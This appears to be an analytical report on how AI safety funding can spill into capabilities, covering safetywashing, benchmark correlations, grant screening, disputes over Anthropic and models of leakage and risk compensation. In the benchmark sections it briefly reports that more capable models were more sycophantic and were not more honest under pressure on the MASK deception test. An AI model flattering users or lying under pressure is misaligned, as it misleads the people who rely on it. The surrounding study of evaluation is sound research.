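A test suite turns a vague aim into a score that machine learning is very good at improving. To find out whether a model could hack a company's network, for example, safety researchers need realistic tasks and an automatic way to score them. A developer using reinforcement learning to train a model to hack needs the same two things. Even if the researchers keep the tasks private, a capability team can learn what is possible from their published results. Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* lists this among the reasons not to do such work at leading AI companies.

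Tests of a model's tendencies speed up capabilities less than tests of its abilities. A model that improves on a deception benchmark such as MASK has become more honest, or better at passing the test, but probably no better at programming. Funders can reduce the spillover from ability tests by asking grantees to publish their results but share the tasks only with other evaluators, though this would make the work harder for outsiders to check.

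### Where safety researchers go

Funders pay for fellowships to bring people into AI safety, but some fellows end up in capability research. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine AI safety and governance programs. About 80% of the alumni still worked in AI safety. About 4.5%, or roughly 30 people, were at frontier AI companies but not on their safety teams. Clay calls the results preliminary. The profiles include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and Clay did not formally define safety work.

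The figure is similar for MATS, the largest program in the data. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that 446 fellows have taken part and about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security. Each fellow gets a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of compute for 12 weeks. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a 2024 survey, three alumni described their work as capability research. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage of training that gives a model most of its knowledge, and one of the two combined pretraining with alignment work.

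Even if a fairly large share of trainees left for capabilities work, a safety training program would still shift the balance toward safety, because the safety field is so much smaller. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, and a program trains 100 people. If 80 go into safety and 5 into capabilities, safety grows by 8% and capabilities by 0.05%. If they split evenly, safety still grows by 5% and capabilities by only 0.5%.

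The arithmetic treats all researchers as equally productive, but those a leading developer hires for pretraining may be among the most productive. It also ignores what the fellows would have done otherwise. Some might have gone into capability research anyway, in which case the fellowship didn't cause the move. A shortage of safety funding can also push people into capability research. One grant evaluator knew of people interviewing for capability teams at Anthropic because they wanted a reasonably secure job close to safety work, and those were the jobs available.

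Researchers sometimes leave as a group, as when three from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, founded Mechanize in 2025. The start-up builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data for automating ordinary jobs, and its stated aim is to fully automate the economy. Fortune reported that the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called one of the founders, Tamay Besiroglu, a traitor. Another critic took the news as near confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding capability work. The move doesn't establish that, since researchers can join a field their earlier work never helped. But the founders brought years of experience in measuring what AI can do, which is useful for building tests and training environments.

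### Agents that automate research

An agent that can do alignment research can probably do other AI research too, because both require reading papers, writing code, running experiments and learning from the results. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers worked to improve a numerical score, and given a different score, the same agents could work on making training cheaper.

Capability research may gain more from such agents because more of its results can be scored. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. They think safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure, but they have not measured how much the speedups differ. An experiment could do so by randomly assigning safety and capability researchers to work with or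 without AI and comparing the gains in the two fields.

AI agents that speed up both safety and capability research could still do harm if they speed up capability research more. Suppose a safety method and the dangerous capability it must contain are each four years away. If agents double the speed of safety research and triple that of capability research, the capability arrives after 16 months and the method after 24. The order would reverse for any kind of protection that turned out to be easier to automate than the threat. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI forecasting, which could help predict how and when criminals might attack.

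In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe an argument that alignment research also depends on capabilities, because it needs frontier AI both to study and to do the research. OpenAI, for example, once planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and have it align stronger systems. If the argument is right, some of the capability progress that comes from safety research will in turn help safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the argument as a point in favor of racing to build advanced AI, but they reject racing because haste would leave less time for safety work to succeed.

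### Does spillover make safety subsidies harmful?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Safety research makes AI more useful or easier to build.
2. As a result, AI developers reach dangerous capabilities sooner.
3. They would not have made the same discoveries at about the same time anyway.
4. The lost time does more harm than the safety research does good.

The first premise is true of much work on current models but not of all safety research. Methods for detecting hidden backdoors or unusual inputs do little to improve a model's general abilities, and training an image classifier to resist deliberate attacks usually makes it less accurate on ordinary images. Defenders of useful safety research reply that such work has commercial value if it succeeds, because unreliability is a major obstacle to selling AI. Benchmarks can measure a method's effect on general ability but not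 its effect on how easily a product sells.

Defenders dispute the second premise by pointing out that safety is a small field whose researchers are not trying to advance capabilities. One rough estimate is that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored spillover completely, they would speed up AI progress by less than 1%. If dangerous capabilities were ten years away, they would arrive about five weeks sooner. Even adding a tenth more capability researchers might speed up progress by only 3%, since they would compete for the same computing and ideas.

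Critics can answer that the average is a poor guide. Most safety papers have no effect on capabilities, but one success like RLHF could matter more than a thousand of them, and nobody knows in advance which project it will be. Defenders can partly answer this by pointing out that most of the big capability advances from the safety community, such as GPT-3, came from people who were trying to improve capabilities. A funder can avoid those projects by asking applicants what they intend to build.

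Safety research can also do harm without speeding up research, by making a developer willing to release a system. Suppose a developer will release a system only if the chance of a catastrophe is below 2%, and it holds back its latest system because the chance is 3%. If subsidized research halves that chance, the developer releases the system, and the public faces a 1.5% risk instead of none. The developer accepts more risk than the public would because most of the harm would fall on other people. If the developer would have released the system at 3% anyway, the same research halves the public's risk. The worst case is when a problem looks easier than it is, and researchers fix the visible failures that would have kept a product off the market but leave the serious one.

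The third premise is hard to defend for work with an obvious commercial use. Developers had strong commercial reasons to make chatbots follow instructions, and one of them would have worked out how. But the more likely a developer was to do the research itself, the less safety the subsidy added. In the accounting of losses, spillover comes only from added safety research, so a project that merely replaces a developer's own work causes little spillover and little benefit, but frees the developer's money for other things.

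The fourth premise depends on how one weighs safety gains against capability gains. Suppose one project yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capability, and another yields 1 unit of safety and no capability for the same effort. If each unit of capability does as much harm as X units of safety do good, the first project is worth 10 − X and the second is worth 1. The first is better whenever X is below 9, but a rule against all spillover would choose the second whatever X is.

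Such a rule would exclude a great deal of research. Much progress in machine learning comes from solving problems that people already have, and almost any such solution is useful to somebody. If safety researchers avoided everything useful, they would give up some of the most realistic approaches to alignment in exchange for small delays in capabilities.

Supporters of avoiding spillover mostly accept that the net effect is what matters, but they doubt that researchers can estimate it honestly. A safety researcher at an AI company earns praise for results that improve the product, and can easily come to believe that those results also help safety. As the field grows, the people in it will vary more in judgment and motives. Supporters therefore want researchers to aim to affect general capabilities as little as possible, even though some good projects will fail to meet that standard.

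Despite their disagreement, both sides object to building more capable models just to study their dangers sooner, and to the publicity around ChatGPT. Anthropic had a similar chatbot before ChatGPT came out and used it for research without attracting much attention. So a developer can use RLHF to study alignment without setting off a commercial race, if it is willing to delay the product. A funder of outside research has no control over whether developers delay their products once the results are public.

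## Projects labelled as safety that mainly advance capabilities

RLHF's developers meant it as safety research. Other projects get the safety label for different reasons. If a funder finds that a "safety" project has mostly made AI more capable, there are three possible explanations.

A project labelled as safety that mainly advances capabilities may still be honest work. Its researchers may have set out to make AI safer, and perhaps succeeded, while also producing something that capability teams could use.

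A project labelled as safety may be the result of relabelling, which means giving existing or unrelated work the subsidized name without changing the work. Suppose a laboratory plans to spend $500,000 on making a model answer questions about long documents more accurately. A safety program opens, so the laboratory retitles the project "reliable oversight of long documents" and wins a $500,000 grant for it. The laboratory runs the same experiments and can spend its own $500,000 on something else.

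A project's safety label may also be safetywashing, which means presenting capability improvements as safety progress. Even without a grant, a developer might train a larger model, notice that it scores higher on a test of truthfulness, and announce the result as a safety advance.

Funding genuine safety work that also advances capabilities still adds safety research, and the funder has to weigh that gain against the spillover. Funding relabelled work adds no safety research, even if the work is excellent safety research, because it would have happened anyway. Safetywashing misleads funders about what they are funding, so it can also distort their later grants. The project on long documents is both relabelled and safetywashed. Funders can rarely see what applicants intend, so it is more useful to ask what the applicants would have done without the money and what their results improve.

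### Research on paper in China

Tax records provide more evidence about relabelling than AI safety grants do. The best-known study is *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021). China gives a substantial tax cut to firms that spend more than a certain share of their sales on research and development, and the required share depends on the firm's size.

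Reaching the threshold lowers the tax on all of a firm's profit, so firms are strongly tempted to relabel other spending as research. Suppose a firm has sales of 1,000 and a profit of 100, and its tax rate will fall from 25% to 15% if it spends 3% of sales on research. It now spends 24 and needs to spend 30. Spending 6 more on real research would cut its tax bill by about 11. If nobody noticed, recording 6 of its existing office costs as research would cut the bill by 10 with no extra spending.

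Chen and colleagues linked survey data to tax records to study how firms responded to a major tax reform in 2008. Reported research rose significantly, but some of the increase came from firms relabelling administrative expenses as research, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) explain in a shorter account of the study. Relabelling can show up in a firm's accounts as a drop in other administrative costs just as the firm reaches the threshold, because real research would give it no reason to cut those costs at that point.

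Chen and colleagues estimate that relabelling made up 24.2% of reported research. The figure comes from fitting a mathematical model of firms' choices to the data, not from audits, so it depends on the model being roughly correct. The subsidy also produced some real research, and they estimate that doubling a firm's research would raise its productivity by 9%.

The 24.2% figure isn't a reliable estimate for AI safety funding. Relabelling is easier in AI safety because people disagree about what counts as safety work, whereas research spending has an accounting definition. But expert reviewers read grant proposals, which should make relabelling harder, and tax offices have no such review for most firms.

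The researchers also simulated other policies and found that thresholds work better than ordinary tax credits when relabelling is common. One likely reason is that a credit rewards every unit a firm relabels, while a firm gains nothing by relabelling more than it needs to reach a threshold. A discount on safety compute has the same weakness. A threshold would still encourage some relabelling. If a government gave tax relief to developers that put 10% of their research computing into safety, a developer at 6% might qualify by counting all its RLHF as safety work.

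### Testing the tests

Safetywashing is easiest when a safety test rewards a model simply for being smarter. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how common such tests are. Many of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the nonprofit that lends out the computing cluster. Their method has four steps:

1. They ran 26 chat models, with between half a billion and 180 billion parameters, on 12 tests of general ability. The tests covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
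2. They rescaled the results so that every test had an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Otherwise a test with widely spread scores would have counted for more.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the weights, one for each test, that spread the models' weighted totals as widely as possible. A model's weighted total is its capabilities score.
4. They ran the models on safety benchmarks, reversed some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model, and calculated how closely each benchmark tracked the capabilities score.

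In symbols, the capabilities score of model i is

C_i = w_1·B_i1 + w_2·B_i2 + … + w_12·B_i12

where B_ij is the model's rescaled result on test j and w_j is that test's weight. The squares of the weights add up to 1. This single score captured 70.8% of the variance in the 12 results. The other 29.2% includes differences such as one model being unusually good at mathematics for its general level.

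The correlation in the last step is Spearman's, which compares the order of the models on two measures and ignores the distances between them. With n models and no ties, it is

1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1))

where D is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capabilities and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. D is 4 and the correlation is 0.8, or 80%. If the order were the same on both measures it would be 100%, and if one order were the reverse of the other it would be −100%.

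For comparison, scores on the mathematics parts of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have an 81.5% correlation. The general-ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly | 88.8% |
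| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | –28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | –66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | –87.5% |

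Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capabilities. A developer could report progress on any of those by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. More capable models did worse on some other benchmarks, including WMDP. That result is almost inevitable for WMDP because it is a knowledge test on which correct answers lower the safety score.

Benchmarks on similar topics sometimes gave opposite results. More capable models were better at recognizing moral considerations but also more sycophantic. They did better on ANLI, an older set of deliberately tricky language questions (a correlation of 81.5%), but not at resisting jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues conclude that arguments about what a test ought to measure are a poor guide to whether it tracks capabilities, and that designers of safety benchmarks should report the correlation.

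The choice of formula can also affect how closely a safety measure tracks capabilities. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if it is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always reports 99%. The first is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. The second is overconfident but scores better, at about 0.10, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Across the chat models, good Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test. For a measure of calibration error alone, the correlation was 20.1%.

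Some developers misuse benchmarks even when the makers have explained their purpose. BBQ, a test of social bias, uses ambiguous questions to check whether a model falls back on stereotypes. It also includes versions with enough information to answer correctly, which serve as a comparison. Scores on the comparison questions have a 76.8% correlation with capabilities. Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for reporting these scores as a safety result anyway.

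The team had some stake in the results because its members had built several of the benchmarks, but the results didn't always favor their work. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, helped create both ETHICS, which closely tracked capabilities, and MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that test for harmful behavior, which had a −49.9% correlation with capabilities.

These results are from 2024, and the models tested were far weaker than those of 2026. The correlations can also change. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the study, notes that TruthfulQA seemed less closely tied to capabilities among weaker models, and suggests that sycophancy might likewise start to improve as models get better. In 2025 an overlapping team released the deception benchmark MASK, which compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral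 questions. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A funder would want the study repeated on current models before relying on any one figure, particularly since developers now train models much more heavily to refuse dangerous requests.

### Objections to the correlation test

A correlation across models doesn't show what a research project causes. One commenter on the summary pointed out that newer models may be both more capable and safer because their developers applied more safety research to them. A safety benchmark would then correlate with capabilities even if capability work did nothing for safety. If developers started removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP could turn positive without any change to the test. Someone could also manipulate the result by choosing which models to include. adamk agreed that the correlations don't establish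 causation but called them a practical starting point.

Researchers can test what a project does by applying its method to one model and measuring safety and general ability before and after. Goodfire, for example, taught Gemma 3 to make fewer false claims without making the model any larger. A high correlation between truthfulness and capabilities across 26 other models is not evidence that this work was really capability research. Ren and colleagues accept that comparisons on a single model can isolate a safety gain, but they doubt that researchers will keep using them once a benchmark becomes popular. Researchers who studied whether image classifiers can cope with corrupted pictures had earlier proposed measures that controlled for general ability, but later papers moved away from those measures.

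Another commenter thought that slope might matter more than correlation. Suppose 26 models score between 70 and 73 on a safety test, in exactly the order of their capabilities. The correlation is 100%, but the best model leads the worst by only 3 points, which nobody could advertise as a breakthrough. A safety method that raised a model from 72 to 90 would stand out. Spearman's correlation doesn't measure the size of these differences, because it uses only the order. adamk largely agreed and said the team had focused on correlations to have one standard measure for every benchmark.

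The most important disagreement for funders is whether to support work on a property that improves with scale anyway. Ren and colleagues think safety researchers should mostly leave such properties to capability researchers and work on problems that will persist or get worse. This makes sense if the improvement comes in time. But suppose developers will let AI agents run hospital equipment in two years, and scale alone will take four years to make the agents reliable enough. Research that made them reliable sooner could prevent up to two years of accidents.

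A benchmark can also track capabilities because it fails to measure the property researchers care about. Some researchers use QuALITY to study whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. They might show a judge the model's arguments but not the passage, then check whether the judge reaches the right answer. The 88.8% correlation is for the model's own score, which can differ a lot from the judge's success. The high correlation is a good reason to distrust anyone who presents a higher QuALITY score as a safety result, but a weak reason to reject research on supervision.

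### How funders screen proposals

Ren and colleagues name grant applications as one source of safetywashing, because researchers may describe capability work in terms of safety to appeal to funders. The other two they name are companies' public relations and the habit of treating whatever safety teams publish as safety research.

The clearest published attempt to keep such applications out is *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals worth $20 million over two years. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran the program, now closed, with the philanthropic organizations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Under the call's scope clause, NSF rejected proposals that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on standard tasks.

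NSF also required applicants to define safety precisely, state the conditions under which their system would be safe, and explain how they would test it. It returned proposals that lacked these parts without reading them. These requirements probably limit safetywashing as much as the scope clause does, because a team that mainly wants higher accuracy will struggle to write a convincing safety test.

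The winning projects seem far from the commercial frontier. GRASP Laboratory, a robotics group at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that the first year's $10.9 million went to only 11 projects. One, from GRASP itself, would make learning systems safer by feeding what they learn in operation back into their design. Another, at Harvard, would develop mathematical assurances that AI systems won't stray from their intended behavior, according to NSF.

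The scope clause covers work that improves safety by improving performance, but not safety work that improves performance as a side effect. An interpretability tool that helped capability teams more than safety teams could pass, since its benefit to safety wouldn't depend on the gain in capability. NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, perhaps because it funds security elsewhere. That would rule out much work on jailbreaks, an area where Ren and colleagues found that greater capability didn't help.

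The clause also doesn't prevent relabelling. A control engineer who already planned to study safe robots could submit that plan and meet every requirement. To detect this, a funder would have to ask applicants what they would do without the grant and compare their answers with their recent papers and other applications.

Current programs vary in strictness. The CAIS cluster's rules are close to NSF's clause, while the UK's Alignment Project has been more permissive, as its support for the optimizer study shows. Funders could also ask applicants to measure side effects directly, as in the cybersecurity experiment that Thinking Machines Lab suggests.

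### An ambiguous proposal

Suppose a university team asked NSF for $700,000 to reduce false statements in a model that summarizes patients' records. The team would train the model on better medical text, so that it makes fewer mistakes, and teach it to flag any statement that the record doesn't support.

The project is clearly about safety, because a false statement in a summary could lead a doctor to give the wrong drug. But better medical text would also raise the model's scores on ordinary medical exams. A reviewer could reasonably call that part a standard performance gain that improves safety only as a downstream effect. The team might reply that the clause concerns metrics "unrelated to safety", and that accuracy in medicine is a safety issue. If NSF accepted this argument, almost any medical AI project would be in scope.

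The flagging is easier to defend. The team can measure it without making the model more accurate, by counting the false statements it flags. The team would also have to report how many true statements the model flags, since flagging every statement would catch every error but be useless.

The reviewer must then decide whether the project increases safety "primarily" through better performance. Suppose the original model leaves 100 unflagged false statements in every 1,000 summaries. Better text removes 40% of them, and flagging catches half of the rest, leaving 30.

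| Order of counting | Credit to better text | Credit to flagging | Share from better text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better text first | 40 | 30 | 57% |
| Flagging first | 20 | 50 | 29% |

The gain comes primarily from better performance if the reviewer counts the text first, but not if the reviewer counts the flagging first. So whether the proposal is in scope depends on an arbitrary choice of which to count first.

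A sensible reviewer would avoid the question by funding only the flagging and asking the team to test it on the original model. That would probably cost less than $700,000 and give a clearer result, since any fall in unflagged errors would have to come from the flagging. The team might still use other money to improve the medical text. If it had already set aside its own money for the flagging, the grant would free up that money for the text.

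### Anthropic and the safety label

A safety label can also apply to a whole company. Anthropic describes itself as working on safety and trains some of the world's most capable models. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives its reasons for doing both. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Methods such as debate work only on large models, and researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will require large models. Anthropic also wanted an organization that could quickly put new safety research into real systems.

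Anthropic admitted that this involved a difficult trade-off, because research done for the sake of safety might speed up dangerous technology. It divided its research into three kinds:

- Capabilities research makes models better at any sort of task. Anthropic said it generally didn't publish this work, to avoid speeding up the field.
- Alignment capabilities research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. It includes RLHF, which Anthropic considers real safety research because later safety methods built on it.
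- Alignment science tests whether those methods work and tries to find out what is happening inside the models.

Anthropic therefore doesn't relabel all its capability research as safety research. The dispute is over its larger claim that building frontier models makes AI safer overall.

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic began selling shares to the public, a coalition led by CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". The statement gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The signatories include safety researchers, critics of the whole AI industry, and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Some have interests of their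 own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI, and Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, an alignment organization that competes with developers for researchers.

In *'Not a safe AI company'*, Constantin (2026) reports CAIS's charges that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

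Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered an earlier critic in October. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes Amodei's defense of a "race to the top", in which a responsible company raises standards for the whole industry. Amodei argued that this works only if the company is at the frontier, and he listed nine decisions that had hurt Anthropic commercially. For example, Anthropic had its Mythos models in February but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead.

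The delay is evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, at least when the danger is immediate. But Anthropic held back the release and not necessarily the research, so the delay may have done little to slow capabilities. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

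The lobbying charge is harder to judge. Amodei's list also includes Anthropic's part in California's AI safety law, SB 53. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in the fall, is evidence on the other side. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and doubted that it was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

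Even if all three charges are true, they don't settle whether Anthropic has made AI safer than it would otherwise have been. A reckless company could still improve matters if it replaced a worse one, and a careful company could do harm by making its rivals hurry. Anthropic's case depends on how much safety research would have happened without it and how much it has sped up the race, both of which are hard to observe. OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team supports the argument that safety researchers need a company that takes them seriously. But safety work used only about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in the week it measured. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires.

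Funders can judge a particular project at Anthropic without settling this question. They can ask, as they would of any project, whether it would go ahead without their money and what side effects it might have.

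## How much loss a safety subsidy can bear

A funder should decide how much crowding out, diversion and spillover to accept based on whether it wants to change the amount of safety research, its share of all research or its timing.

### Three tests

The absolute test is the most lenient. A subsidy passes if it increases the total amount of safety research, so it fails only if grantees divert everything or developers cut their own safety research by at least as much as the gift buys. A funder who considers capability progress harmful can make the test stricter by subtracting that harm. In the invented example from the accounting of losses, a gift of 100 added 54 units of safety research and 49.6 of capability. That gift still does net good if a unit of capability does less than 1.09 times as much harm as a unit of safety research does good.

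A subsidy passes the share test if it raises safety's share of all research. This happens whenever the ratio of safety to capability research it adds is higher than the existing ratio. If the world does 500 units of safety research and 10,000 of capability research a year, the existing ratio is 0.05. The gift adds 1.09 units of safety research for each unit of capability research, so safety's share rises from 4.8% to 5.2%.

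This test is easy to pass because safety starts so small relative to capability. A gift that added 54 units of safety could also add almost 1,080 units of capability, twenty times as much, before safety's share fell, so a rising share rules out only enormous losses.

The timing test is usually harder. A subsidy passes if the safety method is ready before the danger it has to contain. Suppose the method needs 3,000 more units of safety research, and the dangerous capability needs 50,000 more units of capability research. Without a subsidy, the method takes six years and the capability five. If the gift of 100 comes every year, the method takes about 5.4 years and the capability slightly under five, so the method is five months late instead of a year late. A gift about twice as large would be enough for the method to be ready first.

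More money works in this example because the gift adds more than 0.06 units of safety per unit of capability, which is the required ratio (3,000 to 50,000). If it added less, no gift would be large enough.

The table shows how much crowding out each test allows if the other losses stay as they were in the accounting.

| Test | Highest crowding-out rate that passes |
|---|---|
| Absolute | Just under 1 |
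| Share, starting from 500 units of safety and 10,000 of capability | 0.96 |
| Share, starting from 500 units of each | 0.43 |
| Timing, with a gift of 100 a year | Fails even at 0 |
| Timing, with a gift of 300 a year | 0.59 |

Even a large rise in safety's share of computing may still leave too little time for safety work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Raising every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing lowers that chance only to 53.6%. If the developers instead agreed on the pace that was best for them as a group, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

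The gap comes largely from Gan's assumption that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing and that the other half grows with the square root of computing. Five times the computing therefore makes learning only 62% faster, while the slower pace gives it almost four times as long. The 75% is a scenario rather than an estimate, and a higher return on computing would make the larger share look better. In Gan's model of compute allocation, safety research also helps more if it comes early, because the knowledge protects every later system. A subsidy that arrives late can therefore lose much of its value even without crowding out or diversion.

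### Kapelko's limit on leakage

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) turns the timing test into a formula. Under the proposal, a regulator would arrange deals in which AI developers share computing power and data, charge the developers a fee, and spend the money on alignment research. The formula would apply to any safety fund that loses some of its money to capability work.

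The fund spends F a year, and a fraction ρ leaks into capability growth. The other symbols are:

- α is how much each unit of money that doesn't leak adds to the rate of safety learning.
- κ is how much each leaked unit adds to the yearly growth of the leading AI's value.
- μ₀ is that yearly growth without the fund.
- τ is how many years of safety research a developer does on a system before releasing it.
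- Γ is how far the leading AI is from the point where competition tempts its developer to release it too early. It is a logarithm, so Γ = 1.5 means that the AI has to become about 4.5 times as valuable.
- L* is how much safety learning it takes to remove that temptation. In the model, L* = 3 corresponds to a 95% chance that a release is safe.

If the fund starts from nothing, safety learning reaches the required level after L*/(τα(1 − ρ)F) years. The leading AI reaches the dangerous point after Γ/(μ₀ + κρF) years. Safety comes first if

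F × [τΓα(1 − ρ) − L*κρ] > L*μ₀

More money helps only if the bracket is positive. Once ρ reaches

τΓα / (τΓα + L*κ)

the bracket is zero or negative, and no amount of money is enough.

With the invented values τ = 2, Γ = 1.5, α = κ = 1 and L* = 3, the limit is 0.5. The next table adds baseline growth of μ₀ = 0.3. For safety to come first, the fund has to spend slightly more than the amount shown.

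| Share that leaks, ρ | Funding needed per year | When safety and the danger both arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 5 years |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 3 years 4 months |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1 year 8 months |
| 0.5 or more | No amount is enough | – |

A leak of 40% makes success five times as expensive. It also brings the danger forward by more than three years, which matters if governments need that time to write laws.

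These results come from a simplified version of the model, which treats the latest rate of safety learning as if it had applied all along. Kapelko also gives a stricter version that adds up the learning year by year. In that version, the early years contribute little, so quadrupling the money only halves the time safety takes. But when the fund is large enough, quadrupling it cuts the time to the dangerous point to almost a quarter, so unlimited funding backfires if there is any leak at all.

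In the stricter version, with the same values and a 20% leak, safety arrives before the danger only if the fund spends between about 0.57 and 3.9 a year. At 10 a year, the danger arrives after eight months and safety after ten. If more than about 24% leaks, safety arrives too late at any level of funding. This limit is less than half the one in the simpler version.

A subsidy can fail the test without doing harm. Kapelko describes a well-funded regulator above the leakage limit as worse than inaction, but the simpler version of the model doesn't support this. With a 60% leak and funding of 1, the danger arrives after 20 months instead of five years, but the chance of a safe release by then is 74%, compared with zero without the fund. The fund could still do harm if other people would have used the lost years to make AI safer, which these numbers don't account for.

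The weakest part of the paper is how it measures ρ. Kapelko takes the correlation between safety benchmarks and general capabilities from Ren and colleagues' safetywashing study, and treats it as the share of the money that leaks into capabilities. But that correlation doesn't measure how a grant was spent. A multiple-choice test of truthfulness had a correlation of 81%, which doesn't mean that 81 cents of every dollar spent on truthfulness goes to capabilities. Some of the correlations were negative, which a share of money can't be. A laboratory could also win a grant to study jailbreaks, a topic with a low correlation, and spend all of it on a coding model.

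Kapelko's formula also counts each dollar toward either safety or capability, whereas research with spillover adds to both. To allow for this, ρ can be replaced with separate figures for safety and capability. If the fund's money had the same effects as the invented gift, each unit would add 0.54 to safety and 0.496 to capability. In the simpler version, the fund would need about 6.8 a year, over twenty times what it needs without losses. In the stricter version, it would fail at any size, even though the same gift easily passes the share test.

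A real funder can't yet run this calculation. Kapelko suggests estimating α from the past effects of alignment spending, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. The structure of the argument still holds without that measurement. If a program's side effects are bad enough, expanding it doesn't help, and the funder has to reduce them first.

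### Risk compensation

All three tests measure research, but a funder presumably wants less danger. More safety research may not reduce danger if developers respond by building or releasing riskier systems, which economists call risk compensation. In the best-known example, Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely offset the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously.

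Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* works out when this could happen with AI. In the simplest version, outsiders do an amount S of safety research, and one developer then chooses how capable a system to release, C. The developer does no safety research itself, so crowding out plays no part. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), and the developer picks C to maximize

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

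Here k is the value the developer puts on life without advanced AI, on a scale where catastrophe is worth zero. The developer's best choice is C = S − k, or zero if that is negative. When C is positive, the probability of survival is e^(−(1 − k/S)).

| Safety research, S | Survival if k = 1 | Survival if k = 0 | Survival if k = −1 | Survival if k = 1 and C can't exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 37% | 14% | 100% |
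| 2 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 37% | 29% | 47% |
| 8 | 42% | 37% | 32% | 69% |
| 16 | 39% | 37% | 35% | 83% |

If k is zero, the developer doubles the system's capability whenever safety research doubles, and the risk never changes. If k is positive, which Trammell considers the more typical case, safety research makes a catastrophe more likely. When S is 1, AI is so dangerous that the developer releases nothing, and everyone survives. More research makes a release worth the risk to the developer. Safety research reduces the risk at every level of research only if the developer thinks life without AI is worse than catastrophe.

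The last column is more realistic, because at any given time there is a limit to how much a developer can gain from more capability. Once the developer reaches that limit, further safety research can only reduce the risk. Trammell points out that if airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. After planes became safe enough for wide use, more safety work made each flight much safer.

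In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger calls the dip in the middle of that column a "ditch of danger". A partly aligned system does many useful things, so companies have a strong incentive to deploy it before they can trust it, whereas nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned one.

Competition can make compensation stronger. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues modeled companies that trade safety for performance. After a breakthrough makes every system safer, each company can take more risk to beat its rivals, and this can cancel the whole benefit. But a company that has already pushed performance as far as is practical can't easily push it further, so all of the safety gain remains.

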